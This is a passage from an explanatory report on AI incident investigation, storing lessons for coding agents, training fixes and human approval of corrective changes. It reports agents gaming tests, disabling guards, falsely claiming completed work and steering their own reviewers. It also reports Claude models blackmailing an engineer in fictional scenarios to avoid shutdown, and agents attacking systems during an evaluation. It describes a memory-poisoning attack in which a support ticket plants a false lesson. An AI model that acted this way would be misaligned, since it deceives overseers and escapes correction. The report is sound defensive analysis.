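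The tip almost qualifies as a near miss, as do the earliest events at OpenAI. Anthropic's decision to publish such cases is encouraging because companies usually give them little attention. It plans to report on model behaviour regularly, with clear criteria for what to include. METR (2026) similarly disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes neither attack exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. These disclosures do not amount to a shared reporting system like NASA's, which lets airlines learn from one another's near misses. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's incident only after the attack was public, and at that point it had not yet detected any of the four incidents recorded in its own files.

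### What an outside investigator adds

Outsiders improved both OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations, partly by asking for data. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR explained what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a second, overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing files for METR, before METR had begun work.

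Someone outside the company may also be the first to notice an incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and reported on 4 August that the model had acted outside the test's limits. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Because the access was deliberate, closing accidental connections would not have prevented the incident.

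How much an outsider can add depends on the terms:

| Investigation or review | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's agents | Six days, with seven agreed questions | Could redact non-public information |
| METR on Anthropic's four incidents, agreed in September | Eight weeks, which both sides can extend, with transcripts from outside the incident period and staff free to share confidential information | Not stated in Anthropic's announcement |
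| METR on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact |
| METR on automated research in the same risk report | The private report and extensive other data | Could redact, but METR could disclose this |

A company with a veto over a review does not always use it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers can also disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

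More damagingly, the agreement with OpenAI excluded the events of May, the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its corrective plan. METR could therefore examine why the agents attacked, but not why people let the evaluation continue on 27 June. It also could not study how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes.

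Critics objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. One proposed giving investigators full editorial independence and the kind of access held by the US board that investigates plane crashes, with a law compelling companies to accept this after a sufficiently serious incident. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it acknowledges that the fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of its judgements during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to enter would not depend on invitations, but employees might be less forthcoming unless the law also protected what they told the investigator, as Denmark's does for pilots and air traffic controllers.

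## How can coding agents turn incidents into lasting changes?

A coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code, can do most of the work between an incident and a corrective change. The change is more likely to last if something enforces it automatically, such as a test or a permission. A lesson stored as text works only if a model reads and acts on it. But an automatic safeguard can be too narrow, as OpenAI found after it rebuilt its package server.

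### The checkout outage, handled by an agent

Suppose the web shop hands its outage to a coding agent the next morning, once the old connection limit is back in place. The agent works through six steps:

| Step | What it produces | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the timeline | A list of events, each linked to a record | The agent can't read support tickets, so it leaves out the first complaint, which came 18 minutes before any alarm |
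| Reproduce the failure | A test with 30 simulated customers per server that fails with a limit of 10 and passes with 100 | The agent simulates only five customers, so the test passes with either limit |
| Write the fix | Code that calculates the limit, so that nobody copies one | The agent lets customers wait longer for a connection, which only hides the queue |
| Search for the same fault | A list of other live settings that match the test system | Many of the matches are correct, and "repairing" them causes another outage |
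| Add a guard | A release tool that refuses limits below 50 unless a second engineer confirms them | The agent can edit the release tool and switch the guard off |
| Add a case to the agent's own evaluation set | A rehearsal in which an agent has to tidy the settings without lowering the limit | The agent finds the postmortem in the code repository and reads the answer |

The test that reproduces the failure can check the diagnosis as well as the fix. If the agent had blamed a memory shortage, it could run a copy of the shop with more memory but the same limit of 10, and checkouts would still time out. The agent should also run the test on the faulty settings before writing the fix, because a test that has never failed may be unable to detect the fault.

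A fix that treats only the symptom can still pass a test. For example, a longer connection timeout lets checkouts eventually succeed, so a test that counts only successes will pass. A test that also required each checkout to finish within a few seconds would expose the problem.

The agent could also weaken the test, for example by cutting the simulated customers from 30 to eight. The simplest protection is to remove the agent's permission to edit the test. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) used a similar restriction in an experiment on code that broke a project's rules. The agents could use a shell and edit other files, but couldn't change the rule files. An outside checker told them where each violation was, and they could make a second attempt if any remained. This feedback allowed cheaper models to repair violations.

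An agent that can't edit the test may still write a fix that works only for the cases it can see. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build and improve other agents, then tested the results on new cases. The builders tended to fit the visible cases, and when optimising an existing agent, none closed more than 5 per cent of the remaining gap to the target on average. The shop should therefore hide some versions of its test from the agent that writes the fix, such as one with 90 customers or a slow payment company.

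The agent's report that it has finished is also weak evidence. The builders in *AgentSWE* claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which draws on its author's own use of agents, warns that a write-up can convince an AI reviewer that the agent succeeded when it didn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating. Agents that launch their own reviewers sometimes give them instructions that lead to softer reviews. The shop's engineers should write the reviewer's instructions themselves and have the reviewer rerun the tests instead of relying on the agent's summary.

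### Where to store the lesson

The six steps leave the shop with several places to put what it has learned:

| Place | Enforced or advised | How widely it applies | How easily it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Enforced, if a failed test blocks the release | Every person or agent who changes that system | One edit is enough, though the version history records it |
| Tool permissions | Enforced | Every task the agent does with that tool, whichever model it runs on | Only an administrator can do it, unless the agent controls its own access |
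| Harness instructions | Advised | Every agent session that loads them | One edit is enough, and a new rule may conflict with the old one |
| Retrievable memory | Advised | Sessions in which the agent looks up the entry | Very easily, since the agent may rewrite its own notes |
| Model training | Advised in effect, because it changes only what the model tends to do | Everyone who uses the model | With difficulty, though later training may weaken the effect |

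The guard in the release tool would have blocked the change whether a person or an agent made it. A written instruction to agents would not have prevented the original outage, because an engineer made the change.

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compared limits enforced by software with limits given as instructions, using similar loops in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. In one version, the harness capped the number of steps and protected certain files, and no agent exceeded the cap. In the other, Claude Code received its limits only as written instructions. Its writing phases frequently ran over, and one reached 67 iterations when the limit was 30. The comparison covered few runs, but a cap enforced by software prevents such overruns by design.

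Enforcement works badly when a rule needs judgement. The release tool can't distinguish a low limit set by mistake from one that makes sense for a very small server. The shop might therefore enforce the minimum and explain in the instruction file when an exception is reasonable.

### Instruction files

Harness instructions often include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such a file. Adding a line to the file is probably the quickest response to an incident, but these files don't generally make agents more successful.

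Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four combinations of agent and model on two sets of real programming tasks. One set had 300 tasks from popular repositories without instruction files, so the agents generated their own. The other had 138 tasks from 12 less well-known repositories whose developers had written files. The changes below are relative to working without a file:

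| Instruction file | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated, popular repositories | Down 0.5 per cent | Up 20 per cent |
| AI-generated, lesser-known repositories | Down 2 per cent | Up 23 per cent |
| Written by developers, lesser-known repositories | Up 2.4 per cent | Up by as much as 19 per cent |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, but the agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, agents used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost.

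In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), which covered 288 runs on three repositories, Claude Code solved 53.3 per cent of its tasks without a context file and 55.6 per cent with one. Codex went from 58.8 to 56.9 per cent. The study was small, with only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. But Khatri also read the attempts that had nearly succeeded and found a likely reason for the lack of improvement. In one, the agent built an entire optimisation but introduced a bug, and more information about the repository would not have supplied the skill it lacked.

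A file can help when it contains a fact that the agent couldn't easily guess. One of Khatri's repositories had a warning that its full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

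Lessons from incidents are often this specific, so tests of a single rule provide the best evidence for them. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents had to extend code in which every existing example contradicted the preferred approach. Without guidance, they used the preferred approach in none of 60 trials. They used it in 38 when given only a code example, and in 59 when given a written rule. In a separate experiment, the rule worked in all 60 trials whether it was in the task description or in an instruction file. After an incident, old code usually still contains the dangerous pattern. If a dozen scripts in the shop copy settings from the test system, an agent will probably do the same unless a rule forbids it or somebody repairs the scripts.

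Rules can conflict as they accumulate. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a file containing two rules that turned out to conflict. One required idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The other required the agents to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify keys. Three agents followed the task. OpenAI's Codex CLI added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 per cent without the file to 67.7 per cent with it.

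The author hadn't planned the conflict, and the hidden tests reflect the author's view of which rule should take priority, so Codex CLI's choice was arguably reasonable. Its reports were a bigger problem. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests, though its own tests may well have passed. The rules file had no measurable benefit to offset this, because the author's checkers found no real bugs with or without it.

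If a team adds one rule after every incident, the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the file:

Pairs of rules = n(n − 1) / 2

Ten rules make 45 pairs that could conflict, and 50 rules make 1,225. Most won't, but nobody is likely to check them all. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites evidence of another problem, that agents become less likely to follow rules as they write more code in one session. A sensible precaution is to link each rule to its incident, give it a review date, and delete the rule once a test or guard enforces it.

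### Memory from failed runs

An agent with retrievable memory looks up only the lessons that seem relevant, which could keep its instructions short. An early method, Reflexion (2023), had an agent describe why it had failed and use the description on later attempts. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) argues that methods of this kind write text for single interactions, so knowledge doesn't accumulate.

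Later methods try to keep the lessons. *ReasoningBank* (2025) extracts general strategies from both successful and failed runs, and reports consistently better performance with less redundant exploration. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) divides the work into attempting tasks, reflecting on the results and curating the notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets an agent improve the procedure for writing the notes, and reached higher accuracy on its training tasks than *Agentic Context Engineering* with about a fifth as many practice runs.

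These gains may not last if the agent keeps rewriting its notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that such memories help at first, then deteriorate, and can end up worse than no memory. The same experiences produced notes of different quality depending on when the model updated them, which suggests that the rewriting is the cause. In one experiment, agents that could keep, delete or merge their records mostly kept the originals, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to merge them. In the shop, "don't copy connection limits from the test system" might gradually turn into "don't change settings files". A link from each note to the full postmortem would let an agent or an engineer recover the original meaning.

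A lesson can also be correct and still not help. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested whether procedures drawn from past failures helped agents verify 31 programs. The agents also worked with only the full rules, and with the rules plus general advice of the same length as the procedures. With the procedures, DeepSeek's model verified one program fewer than with the rules alone and two fewer than with the general advice. It also reached its spending limit in 23 trials, compared with 14 in each of the other conditions. A gap of one or two programs could easily be chance. Still, the comparison with general advice is needed to tell whether lessons from past failures help more than advice such as "plan and check your work".

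False lessons are more dangerous. AI systems still misdiagnose many incidents, so an agent that stores a lesson after every investigation will store some wrong ones. Suppose the shop's agent wrongly blames an outage on a memory shortage and writes "if checkouts time out, add memory". In the next outage, another agent follows the note. Adding memory requires restarting the servers, which clears the waiting requests and briefly restores checkouts. The agent then records that the advice worked, so two incidents now seem to support the false lesson.

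To avoid this, an agent could store an untested diagnosis as a hypothesis and treat it as a lesson only when a test reproduces the failure. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) proposes a similar approach for coding agents' memories. It links each lesson to its source, manages it over time, and checks it against later coding tasks that contain traps.

An attacker could also plant a false lesson. In the shop example, someone might write in a support ticket that the database team has approved low connection limits during sales. An agent drafting a timeline could read the ticket and save the claim. Weeks later, another session could retrieve it as one of the company's own lessons, with no sign that an outsider wrote it. The email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot exploited a similar weakness, but an instruction planted in memory could affect many later tasks. It would help to record the source of each note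 and to keep outside text from automatically becoming a lesson. Even if an agent acted on the false lesson, the release tool would still block a limit of 10 unless a second engineer confirmed it.

### Training the model

Training can carry a lesson to every user of a model, and it can also improve how the model recovers from its mistakes. *FC-SWE* (2026) restores the code after a failed repair and trains the model to try again, given the failed patch and the test results. On 500 standard programming tasks, the trained model solved 2.9 percentage points more of them at the first attempt than a model trained without these second attempts.

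Changing how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations is harder. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. It concluded that the main problem was that nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, rather than that training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.

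The obvious fix was to train the model on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the word fragments that models process.

| Training examples for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI refuses in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
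| An AI refuses in similar scenarios and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same approach with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples but needed about 1/28 as much text. It also led to better results on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on such audits. In the same way, training on similar scenarios brought the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier production model, close to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

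The quality of the explanations seems to have been crucial. As a last step, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice examples to fit the principles that Anthropic wants it to follow. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. However, the experiments mainly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

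Training on the test also makes the problem harder to detect, because the score improves while much of the misbehaviour remains. An incident used as a training example therefore can't serve as an independent test of the repair. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick for bypassing a model's safeguards.

Other results are mixed on how well such lessons generalize and persist. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models were first trained on different documents about how they should behave, and they adopted different values after identical alignment training. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and that documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial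 difference in realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues had found that their improvements survived later training, so the outcome may depend on the documents, the model or the training that follows.

Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than a new experiment, but it carries some weight because it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and from the same company, which would benefit from a more favourable assessment. The results with advice examples are therefore better read as an encouraging case than as what developers should normally expect.

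AI agents can now search for such repairs themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or reward hacking, in small models. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluator. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the best-scoring method also improved the result on a test the agents did not know about.

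The agents had to improve results on three to five different tests at once, and they scored zero if any one result did not improve. When they optimised for only one test, the results did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also kept the hidden test out of the agents' reach and had another model check the agents' code for shortcuts. The setting was favourable because each kind of misbehaviour already had several good public tests, whereas a new incident usually provides only one example.

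The shop rents its model and can't retrain it, but it could send the model's developer its new evaluation case. It should keep a few variations to itself, perhaps with a dangerous time limit or queue length instead of a connection limit. If the next model passes only the case the developer has seen, the shop will know the lesson didn't carry over to similar cases.

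## What does human approval of a corrective change add?

Human approval adds most when the approver knows something the author and the tests have missed. Many approvers don't, because they have too many changes to read or no longer know the system well. The web shop's coding agent can produce a fix, a test and a new guard in a morning, and an engineer then has to decide whether to release them. Microsoft is investing in AI tools that write and validate Windows fixes from start to finish, but is keeping people in code review.

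### Four purposes of approval

Companies ask for approval for several reasons, and an approver can serve one purpose while failing at another:

| Purpose | Example in the web shop | What the approver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Noticing that a longer timeout only hides the queue | Time to read the change and its tests |
| Knowing the context | Remembering that a sale starts on Friday | Recent experience of the system |
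| Accountability | Explaining later why the change went ahead | Enough understanding to explain it |
| Separation of duties | Stopping one employee from secretly redirecting payments | Independence from the author |

Software can enforce the separation of duties by refusing any change whose author and approver are the same person. A dishonest engineer then needs an accomplice, or a colleague who approves changes without reading them. But an agent that works through an engineer's account might be able to approve its own change. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent treated a "GO" from another as authorisation. The release tool should therefore accept approvals only through a channel that agents can't write to.

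When a ticket names the person who approved a change, investigators know whom to ask, but that person can explain the decision only if they understood the change. If the approver had only ten minutes to review it, punishing them would bring back the fear that blameless review is meant to remove. Investigators would learn more by asking why the approver had so little time.

### A fix that caused an outage

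On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, which includes the email service Exchange Online, began to fail for customers around the world. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft traced it to a July software update, itself a fix for an earlier problem, to the gateway servers that customers' connections pass through to reach Exchange Online. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online used and was not present in standard Windows.

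Under heavy load, the update caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait for the same locked resource. The contention used up a server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding.

The update had passed its load tests and reached every gateway without trouble in a staged release over several weeks, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). But Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the load tests concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the contention is worse on newer machines with more. The simulated traffic also differed from real traffic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026). The staged release put the update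 on real machines, but more than three months passed before the load was high enough to expose the bug.

Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was then out of service, traffic from the Teams messaging app had moved to it about 15 hours earlier, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft writes that this combination was within normal limits and would have caused no harm without the bug.

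When a server failed, its traffic moved to healthy ones. If total traffic stays the same and spreads evenly, and a share u of the servers is out of service, the load on each remaining server is:

Load = normal load × 1 / (1 − u)

With 14 per cent of capacity missing, each remaining server carries 1.16 times its normal load. At the worst point, less than two hours into the outage, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding. By the same calculation, the rest faced more than five times their normal load.

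Engineers took about three hours to establish that missing servers, rather than extra customers, were causing the overload. Restarted servers failed again as soon as traffic returned. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers wrote a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), they began releasing it at 7:20 UTC on 13 November. The outage had started 15 hours earlier, at 16:20 UTC on 12 November (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 2026).

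### Could an approver have stopped it?

In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, the software architect Chris Woodruff (2026) thinks that competent people had reviewed the fix, but gives no source. Microsoft's account describes testing and staged release. The outage is therefore clear evidence that a tested corrective change can cause an incident, but much weaker evidence about human review.

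It does suggest what an approver would have needed to ask. Someone who knew that the newer gateway servers had more cores could have asked which machines the load tests used, but reading the code might not have prompted that question. An approver could also have asked how engineers would undo the update three months later. A switch that kept the old behaviour available might have saved many of the 15 hours, although engineers would have had to keep testing both versions.

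Requiring human approval for the other events that day would probably not have helped. Teams traffic moved automatically, as it normally does when there is a problem, and an approver who checked the remaining capacity against Microsoft's usual limits would have found it sufficient. An approver can check a change against the limits a company knows about, but the July bug had lowered the real limit without anyone noticing.

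The repair on 13 November was a corrective change too, and millions of people were waiting for it. Every hour spent on approval would have added an hour to the outage. Engineers reduced the risk by bringing servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific.

The risk of waiting for approval depends on how often the failure recurs. One type of cloud incident mentioned earlier recurred 11 times in 15 days, so a two-day wait would have allowed about one and a half more incidents on average, unless a mitigation was preventing them. For a failure that happens once in 17 years, like the one in the shop's fault tree, the same wait adds almost no risk.

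### The cause named determines the remedy

In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the low capacity to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but in its final report it cited planned maintenance instead. People can postpone planned maintenance, so the final explanation suggests a remedy other than repairing an unexpected fault, such as requiring engineers to check where Teams traffic is going before they take servers out of service.

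A dispute about Amazon raises the same issue. According to Woodruff, the Financial Times linked outages in Amazon's retail business in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes, and Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of them. Both statements could be true. An engineer can write faulty code by hand after taking bad advice from an AI tool, and an agent can change a setting without writing any code. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in how people describe such failures, but the distinction also affects what a company should change:

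| Cause named | Likely remedy | What the remedy would miss |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool wrote faulty code | A senior engineer approves AI-written code | The same fault in code that a person wrote |
| An engineer followed bad AI advice | Engineers check the advice against the original records | Faults that involved no advice |
| An agent or engineer had too much access | Remove the access | Mistakes within the access that remains |
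| The tests were unrealistic | Test with live hardware and traffic patterns | Deliberate misuse |

A rule that covers only AI-written code would not have applied to Microsoft's July update if Microsoft is right that AI agents played no part in the outage. Such a rule also gives engineers a reason to describe AI-written code as their own. Replit separated its development and live databases after the deletion of July 2025. That separation avoids both problems because it applies to every command from the development agent and doesn't depend on an approver's attention.

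### What is known about reviewers

Good evidence on the effect of approval would compare similar changes with and without it. But the available figures mostly measure how AI tools affect the amount and quality of code that reviewers receive.

Anthropic retested its AI reviewer on the bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning. Whether the reviewer found the bug depended on which model it used, and perhaps also on how much of the surrounding code it was given. A person who sees only the changed lines also lacks that context.

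Woodruff cites three sets of figures, from DORA (Google's research programme on software delivery) and two companies, Faros AI and CodeRabbit. Two of the sets concern pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting.

| Source | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, 2025 | Surveys | AI use goes with faster delivery but less stable software |
| Faros AI | About 22,000 developers | On teams that use AI heavily, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 per cent, and median review time rose about fivefold |
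| CodeRabbit | 470 open-source pull requests | An average of 10.83 issues in AI-generated requests and 6.45 in human ones |

DORA's result is an association. Teams under pressure to deliver may adopt AI tools sooner and also break more things, whatever tools they use. The Faros figure means about 3.4 times as many incidents per request, but Woodruff says that AI-generated requests are often several times larger. If they were three times as large, the rate per line would have risen by only about 14 per cent. Larger requests are still a problem, because an approver has to decide on the whole request. Reviews may take longer because people read more carefully or because requests wait longer in a queue.

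A survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, covered 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages* that 81 per cent of the leaders knew of an incident in the previous six months linked to AI coding tools. The leaders also said that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reaches customers before their teams fully understand it.

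Undo benefits from such answers, and managers can only estimate how well their teams understand the code. But if the 35 per cent figure is roughly right, many approvers are accepting responsibility for changes they couldn't explain afterwards.

A large company could measure the benefit of approval directly by sending a random half of its low-risk changes to an approver and releasing the rest after automatic checks alone. If approval cut the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the company would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The company shouldn't run this experiment on payment code, so it would learn little about the changes for which approval matters most.

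### Too many requests

Woodruff attributes weak reviews mostly to the volume of code. If each of eight engineers produces three times as much code, the team must either spend far more time on reviews or approve changes with little thought. Someone who approves 300 lines after ten minutes has spent two seconds on each line. Woodruff adds that companies reward engineers for finishing features, not for sending back changes they couldn't explain.

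Suppose the shop makes 100 changes a month, five of them faulty, and an approver with enough time catches 60 per cent of the faults, so two get through. An AI tool then triples the number of changes to 300, 15 of them faulty. If the approver has no extra time and now catches only 30 per cent, 10.5 faults get through each month, more than five times as many as before.

The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of this problem. If 20 of 1,000 requests are faulty, a perfect approver accepts 98 per cent. So does someone who rejects one request in 50 at random, but they stop only 0.4 of the 20 faulty ones on average. The company can tell the two apart only if it knows which requests were faulty.

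### Agreeing with the agent

An approver who has plenty of time may still rely too much on the agent's explanation. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's fixes are wrong. If the approver investigates independently and misses one wrong fix in five, 1 per cent of all the agent's fixes are wrong but still approved. If the approver instead reads the agent's diagnosis, is convinced by it and misses four in five, that rises to 4 per cent. The ticket shows the same approval in both cases. Two safeguards are much weaker when they share a source of error, as in the fault tree for the shop.

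In Undo's survey, 93 per cent of leaders said that an AI hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, had led to a wrong diagnosis of a problem's cause. A fix based on a wrong diagnosis can still be good code, and an approver who checks only the code would then have no reason to reject it.

PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, predicts that AI code review will be better than human review on average but worse in rare cases, even when a person also checks. It adds that these rare cases are the ones that wake engineers at night. If this prediction is right, approvers will repeatedly see the AI reviewer succeed and have less and less reason to question it before it misses something serious.

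People can also dismiss correct warnings without an AI's influence. Requiring a human decision did not stop OpenAI's on-call staff from doing so before the attack on Hugging Face, or Anthropic's reviewers from doing so with faulty training environments.

### Losing knowledge of the system

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". One of them, quoted in a presentation published by InfoQ, is that the people supervising automatic systems at the time had once done the work by hand, and were using skills that the next generation of supervisors would have no chance to learn.

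The same could happen to people who approve an agent's repairs. Suppose the shop has 24 incidents a year and six engineers who take turns on call, so each handles four. If an agent resolves the 18 easiest, each engineer handles only one a year, probably a hard one. InfoQ (2026) calls this the Leftover Principle and warns that people who join an incident after an AI system has worked on it may lack situational awareness.

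Some of the knowledge is recent. Great Circle (2026) points out that an engineer who worked on a service last week may notice a discrepancy that nobody else would see. If an agent did last week's work, the engineer has no such memory. In the shop, an engineer who had recently investigated slow checkouts might remember that each server normally serves about 30 customers at once, and immediately reject a connection limit of 10.

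Engineers could also once learn about code by asking the person who wrote it. In Maestro's podcast episode *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache describes an engineer who uses a standard command to find out who wrote a broken piece of software, then asks that person for help. The command still gives a name, but the named developer may have only prompted an AI tool and may know no more about the code than the engineer does. Perhaps only the person who approved the change read it closely, or perhaps nobody did.

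These arguments are based on experience, without measurements of how quickly engineers lose their skills. The InfoQ presentation also mentions an apparent counterexample, the compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions that few engineers now write themselves. But a compiler does a narrow job predictably, so its users rarely need to step in. An agent that repairs live systems behaves partly at random and hands engineers the cases it can't solve, which are the ones they need practice to handle.

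### Making approval more useful

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval less often. Suppose that 60 of the shop's 300 monthly changes affect checkout, payments or live settings, and that these contain 10 of the 15 faults. An approver who reads only those 60, with enough time for each, catches six faults, compared with 4.5 if the same attention were spread over all 300. More importantly, reading only those 60 lets through four of the 10 dangerous faults instead of seven.

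This works only if the company requires approval for the right changes. The number of people a mistake could affect is a better basis for choosing them than how complicated the code looks. Microsoft's July update may not have looked difficult, but it affected servers that Exchange Online cannot bypass, so a failure could stop email for almost everyone.

The agent can also make each request easier to judge by attaching evidence. For the checkout repair, the request might answer five questions:

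| Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|
| What caused the outage? | The connection limit fell from 100 to 10 at 14:02, as the two attached settings files show |
| Does the repair work? | The attached test fails on the old settings and passes on the new ones |
| What have you not tested? | The newest servers, and traffic as heavy as on a sale day |
| What would happen if it failed? | Checkout could stop on all 20 servers |
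| How can we undo it in three months? | A switch restores the old code, and an engineer tests it every month |

An approver can add the most in response to the third answer, because it identifies conditions that the tests didn't cover. It would have mattered most for Microsoft's update. However, the agent may not know what it has missed, and agents sometimes claim to have finished work when their own records show otherwise. The approver should therefore open at least one original record and, for the riskiest changes, write down a likely cause before reading the agent's diagnosis. These checks take longer, which is another reason to limit the number of requests.

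Practice can replace some of the experience that engineers lose. Google re-enacts old outages to train new engineers to respond to them, and the shop could train approvers the same way. Once a month, it could give an engineer the original records of an old incident and an agent's proposed repair, which is sometimes wrong. The engineer would approve or reject the repair and explain why. The shop could also put a few deliberately faulty changes in the normal queue, with their release blocked, and count how many the approvers reject. It should tell everyone about these tests in advance and use the results to change the workload or the evidence attached to each request. If it used the results to punish individuals, approvers would have a reason to reject anything unfamiliar, including repairs that customers need.

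## Which corrective changes can be approved automatically?

A company can reasonably approve a change automatically when a mistake would do limited damage and an independent check would catch it quickly. Most rollbacks and many small code changes meet that standard. A person should review changes that give an agent more access or weaken the tests and alarms used to monitor it, even when they look trivial.

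### What is already automatic

Software has made some corrective changes without individual approval for years. Server-management software restarts crashed programs, and release tools can undo a release when measurements worsen. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* recommends automatic rollback, partly so that developers don't have to watch each release. A rollback returns the system to a version that has worked before. A restart is a weaker fix because it leaves the bug in place. In Microsoft's November outage, restarted servers failed again as soon as traffic returned, so a tool should try only a few restarts before it calls an engineer.

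In a staged release, software also decides after each stage whether to continue, without a person's approval. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* lists Amazon's typical waits: at least an hour after the first machine, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. The release tool may also wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100. If a fault affects 1 per cent of requests, 100 requests have a 63 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. For a fault that affects one request in a thousand, the chance is under 10 per cent, so the longer waits are useful.

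Most programs also depend on packages that other people write, and GitHub's Dependabot proposes updates to them. In a survey for *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), 19 respondents wanted the bot to merge some updates automatically, and some developers thought passing tests should be enough. That works for ordinary bugs if the tests are good, but the web shop's tests check that customers can buy things, and a package that also stole passwords could pass them all. Waiting a few days before installing a new version gives others time to notice such a package, although an urgent security fix may not be able to wait.

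### Code that no person reviews

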